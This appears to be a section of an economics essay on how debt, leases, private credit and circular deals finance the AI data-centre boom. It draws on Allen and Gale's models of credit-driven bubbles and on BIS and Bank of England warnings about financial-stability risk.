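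### When somebody else takes the loss

Fund managers can have a reason to take bad bets. Allen and Gorton (1993), in *Churning Bubbles*, showed that bubbles can arise because managers know more than the investors who hire them. Some managers have no useful information and no need to raise cash or spread risk, but they trade anyway because they can profit at their investors' expense. All the traders in the model are rational, and trading ends after a finite time.

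Suppose a manager keeps a fifth of any profit and bears none of the losses. A trade has an even chance of making $50 million or losing $60 million. On average, the trade loses $5 million, but the manager gains $5 million and the investors lose $10 million. The manager may be as cautious as anyone else, but risks only their reputation on this trade.

Borrowing works in much the same way. Suppose an asset costs $100 and has a 40 percent chance of paying $200, and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected payoff is $80, so no risk-neutral or risk-averse buyer would spend $100 of their own money on it. But suppose the buyer can borrow $80 without interest and doesn't have to repay the loan if the asset pays nothing. The buyer then stakes $20 for a 40 percent chance of keeping $120, an expected payoff of $48. A risk-averse buyer with logarithmic utility would accept even if the $20 were half their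 wealth.

The lender expects to get back only $32 of the $80. The buyer's expected gain of $28 and the lender's expected loss of $48 add up to a loss of $20, the amount by which the asset is overpriced.

*Bubbles and Crises* (Allen and Gale, 2000) builds this into a model of asset prices. Investors with no money of their own borrow from banks to buy an asset in fixed supply, and they bid as if the outcomes in which they would default could not happen. If buyers in the example could borrow the asset's full price, and buying it involved no other cost, competition would push the price to $200.

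A riskier asset is even more attractive to these buyers. If the asset paid $400 with 20 percent probability, it would still be worth $80, but the buyer who stakes $20 would expect $64 instead of $48.

### Why a lender might agree

A lender who understood the bet would refuse to lend. To break even, the lender would have to demand the full $200 whenever the asset paid, which would leave the buyer with nothing.

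In Allen and Gale's model, banks lend to speculators because they can't see what borrowers buy. Suppose nine borrowers in ten are sure to repay and the tenth is buying the risky asset. If each borrows $80, the bank breaks even by asking each to repay about $85. The speculator still expects $46 from a stake of $20, and the safe borrowers' interest covers the bank's losses.

This explanation fits some AI loans better than others. A lender to a company that owns a single data centre knows what the money is for, though not what the data centre will be worth in ten years. A lender who plans to sell the loan has less reason to care about that future value. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence from Pedro Gete and Amparo Mercader that some lenders now make data centre mortgages in order to sell them.

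Borrowing can also feed a bubble when the loans are safe for lenders. Doblas-Madrid and Lansing deliberately keep the loans in their model small enough for the collateral to cover them after a crash. The investors therefore bear their own losses, and they overpay only because they hope to resell.

### When credit has to keep growing

Allen and Gale also show how a bubble can depend on future lending. In this version, trading ends on a known date and everyone knows what the asset will pay. The only uncertainty is how much credit the next buyers will have. In their example, credit is 1 today and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 next period. The table shows what happens as the cost of investing falls, which makes buyers compete harder for the asset.

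| Cost of investing | Fundamental value | Price | Credit needed next period to avoid default | Chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 1.21 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 1.74 | 87% |

In the last row, borrowers default unless credit grows by 74 percent. A crisis can therefore happen while lending is still increasing, because the prices buyers paid already reflected the growth they hoped for. Allen and Gale note that backward induction would rule out the bubble if everybody could foresee the collapse exactly. The bubble survives a known last date because nobody knows how much credit lenders will supply before then, and because the buyers can default.

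### From cash flow to debt

Until recently, this theory barely applied to the hyperscalers, which paid for most of their investment with cash from their businesses. In *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found that these companies had long carried much less debt than other American firms, but that their spending was outgrowing their cash flow.

The largest cloud companies have since borrowed heavily and were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to the Reuters report *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. That is more than a third of what the five hyperscalers expect to spend on equipment and buildings that year, though some of the money may replace older debt.

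Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers, has grown from a low base. Aldasoro and colleagues put outstanding private loans to AI companies at more than $200 billion, almost 8 percent of all private credit, and estimate that the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. They count "big data" and cloud companies as AI companies, so not all of this money is for data centres.

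Lease commitments are even larger. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate from the rating agency Moody's that the hyperscalers have promised to pay about $970 billion in rent, $660 billion of which isn't yet on their balance sheets.

Some of these leases are with companies that exist only to own a data centre. One of them, Beignet, owns Meta's Hyperion project. The investment firm Blue Owl paid about $2.5 billion for the equity that Meta sold, and Beignet then borrowed $27 billion, so debt covers about 90 percent of the project's cost. Meta has agreed to rent the site under five four-year leases that run from 2029 to 2049, but it can leave at the end of any of them. If it does, the site goes up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if it sells for less than a guaranteed price.

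Under the guarantee, Meta's shareholders still bear much of the risk. If Meta left because the world had too many data centres, the site would probably sell for little and Meta would owe a lot. The lenders would lose money mainly if Meta couldn't pay.

Beignet pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest, which Meta will pay through its rent, will total more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. He thinks Meta accepts this cost because investors value it like a software company, and adding the debt to its accounts could threaten that valuation. If so, the arrangement benefits Meta only as long as shareholders don't treat the promised rent and guarantee as debt.

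### A circular deal

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy from that supplier. Google's relationship with Anthropic is partly circular, since Google may invest up to another $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion at Google Cloud.

Suppose Google pays Anthropic $10 billion for new shares, and Anthropic spends it all on computing power that costs Google $6 billion to supply. Google gets its $10 billion back and reports it as revenue, with $4 billion of operating profit. In effect, it has bought the shares with computing power that cost it $6 billion. That may be a good investment, but the revenue isn't evidence that anyone outside the two companies wants the product.

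In this case the circular part is fairly small. The $10 billion would cover about 8 percent of Anthropic's commitment, and Anthropic booked $17 billion of revenue from its own customers in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Outsiders can't always make this calculation for other companies. The BIS has warned that firms often disclose little about such deals and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to more than one lender, according to Quartz (2026).

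### How losses would spread

Debt can force a company to sell many of its assets after a moderate fall in prices. Suppose a neocloud owns $10 billion of chips and owes $8 billion, and its lenders don't let the debt exceed 80 percent of the chips' value. If chip prices fall by 10 percent, the company has to sell $4 billion of chips to get its debt back down to the limit. With $5 billion of debt and a 50 percent limit, it would have to sell only $1 billion.

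The most likely buyers are other AI companies, which may be short of money for the same reason. If they can't buy, prices fall further and force more sales. In the BIS model from *The AI investment race*, such sales cause losses that grow with debt.

The same model includes the stakes that AI companies hold in one another. If a developer fails, a supplier that invested in it loses a customer and the value of its stake at the same time. The supplier may then cut its own orders or fail to pay its lenders. A failure is more likely to spread when a few companies are at the centre of the network, as they are in AI.

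Landlords and their lenders could lose money before the hyperscalers do. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that a hyperscaler with too much capacity may move its work into the data centres it owns and give up rented ones as their leases end. Many landlords have a single tenant, and he estimates that debt typically pays for 70 to 80 percent of the buildings and power equipment.

A crash can happen without debt, however. The internet boom involved little borrowing against technology shares, as *Why Bubbles Occur* notes, and those shares still collapsed in price. Debt mainly affects who else loses money and whether the losses force other people to sell.

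### What lenders and shareholders expect

Shareholders and lenders seem to have different expectations of AI. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private lenders charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers. They conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk of AI or shareholders overestimate its profits.

The two prices may be compatible, because lenders don't earn more when a company does very well. The company in the earlier example will be worth either $8 trillion or $500 billion. If it owes $100 billion, its lenders are repaid in both cases and have no reason to charge much interest, while shareholders can reasonably pay a high price for the chance of $8 trillion. This argument fails for a company that might be worth less than its debts.

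Lenders do seem to charge more for riskier debt. They accept 6.58 percent from Beignet, which has Meta's guarantee, but Baker's figures show a yield of more than 16 percent on CoreWeave's long-term debt.

### How worried central banks are

The Bank of England's warnings grew more specific during 2026. In July it found that borrowing in stock markets had increased significantly since December but the British financial system remained resilient, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). In November the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one area more likely to spread, Reuters reported. It also said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls.

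BIS publications have moved in the same direction. In a January bulletin, Aldasoro and two colleagues judged that the risks to the economy and financial stability appeared moderate. In June, the BIS's annual report warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit as badly as the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). The bulletin gives its authors' views rather than the institution's, so the difference isn't strictly a change in the BIS's position.

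In January, part of the case for calm was that AI investment was only about 1 percent of American GDP, similar to the shale oil boom of the 2010s. The bulletin also cited forecasts that yearly spending on American data centres would rise by $100 billion to $225 billion over five years. The hyperscalers' worldwide capital spending has since risen by well over $300 billion in one year. In the bulletin's own data, a boom's size was also an imperfect guide to the slowdown that followed. The American technology boom of the 1990s was small relative to GDP but preceded the sharpest slowdown of the past investment booms it examined.

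Other reasons for calm have held up better. The hyperscalers still pay for most of their spending themselves. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion and its free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, was −$9.1 billion, so its businesses must have supplied about $42 billion. Private credit funds are also less exposed to panics than banks, because most lock up their investors' money for years. AI loans make up only about 5 percent of the average fund's lending. Van Nieuwerburgh, who describes many of the weak points, thought in March that it would be premature to call the sector a systemic risk.

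Founders' stakes are evidence that the people running AI companies are gambling with their own money as well as other people's. If Dario Amodei's only other wealth were the money from the few Anthropic shares he sold in the listing, he would have 98.6 percent of his fortune in one company. Under logarithmic utility, someone in that position who thought the shares were equally likely to succeed or become worthless would keep them only if success multiplied their price by about 72. Amodei may think the chance of failure is well below half. He may also value control of the company more than money, or feel that the roughly $280 million he has already received is enough to live on if he loses the rest.
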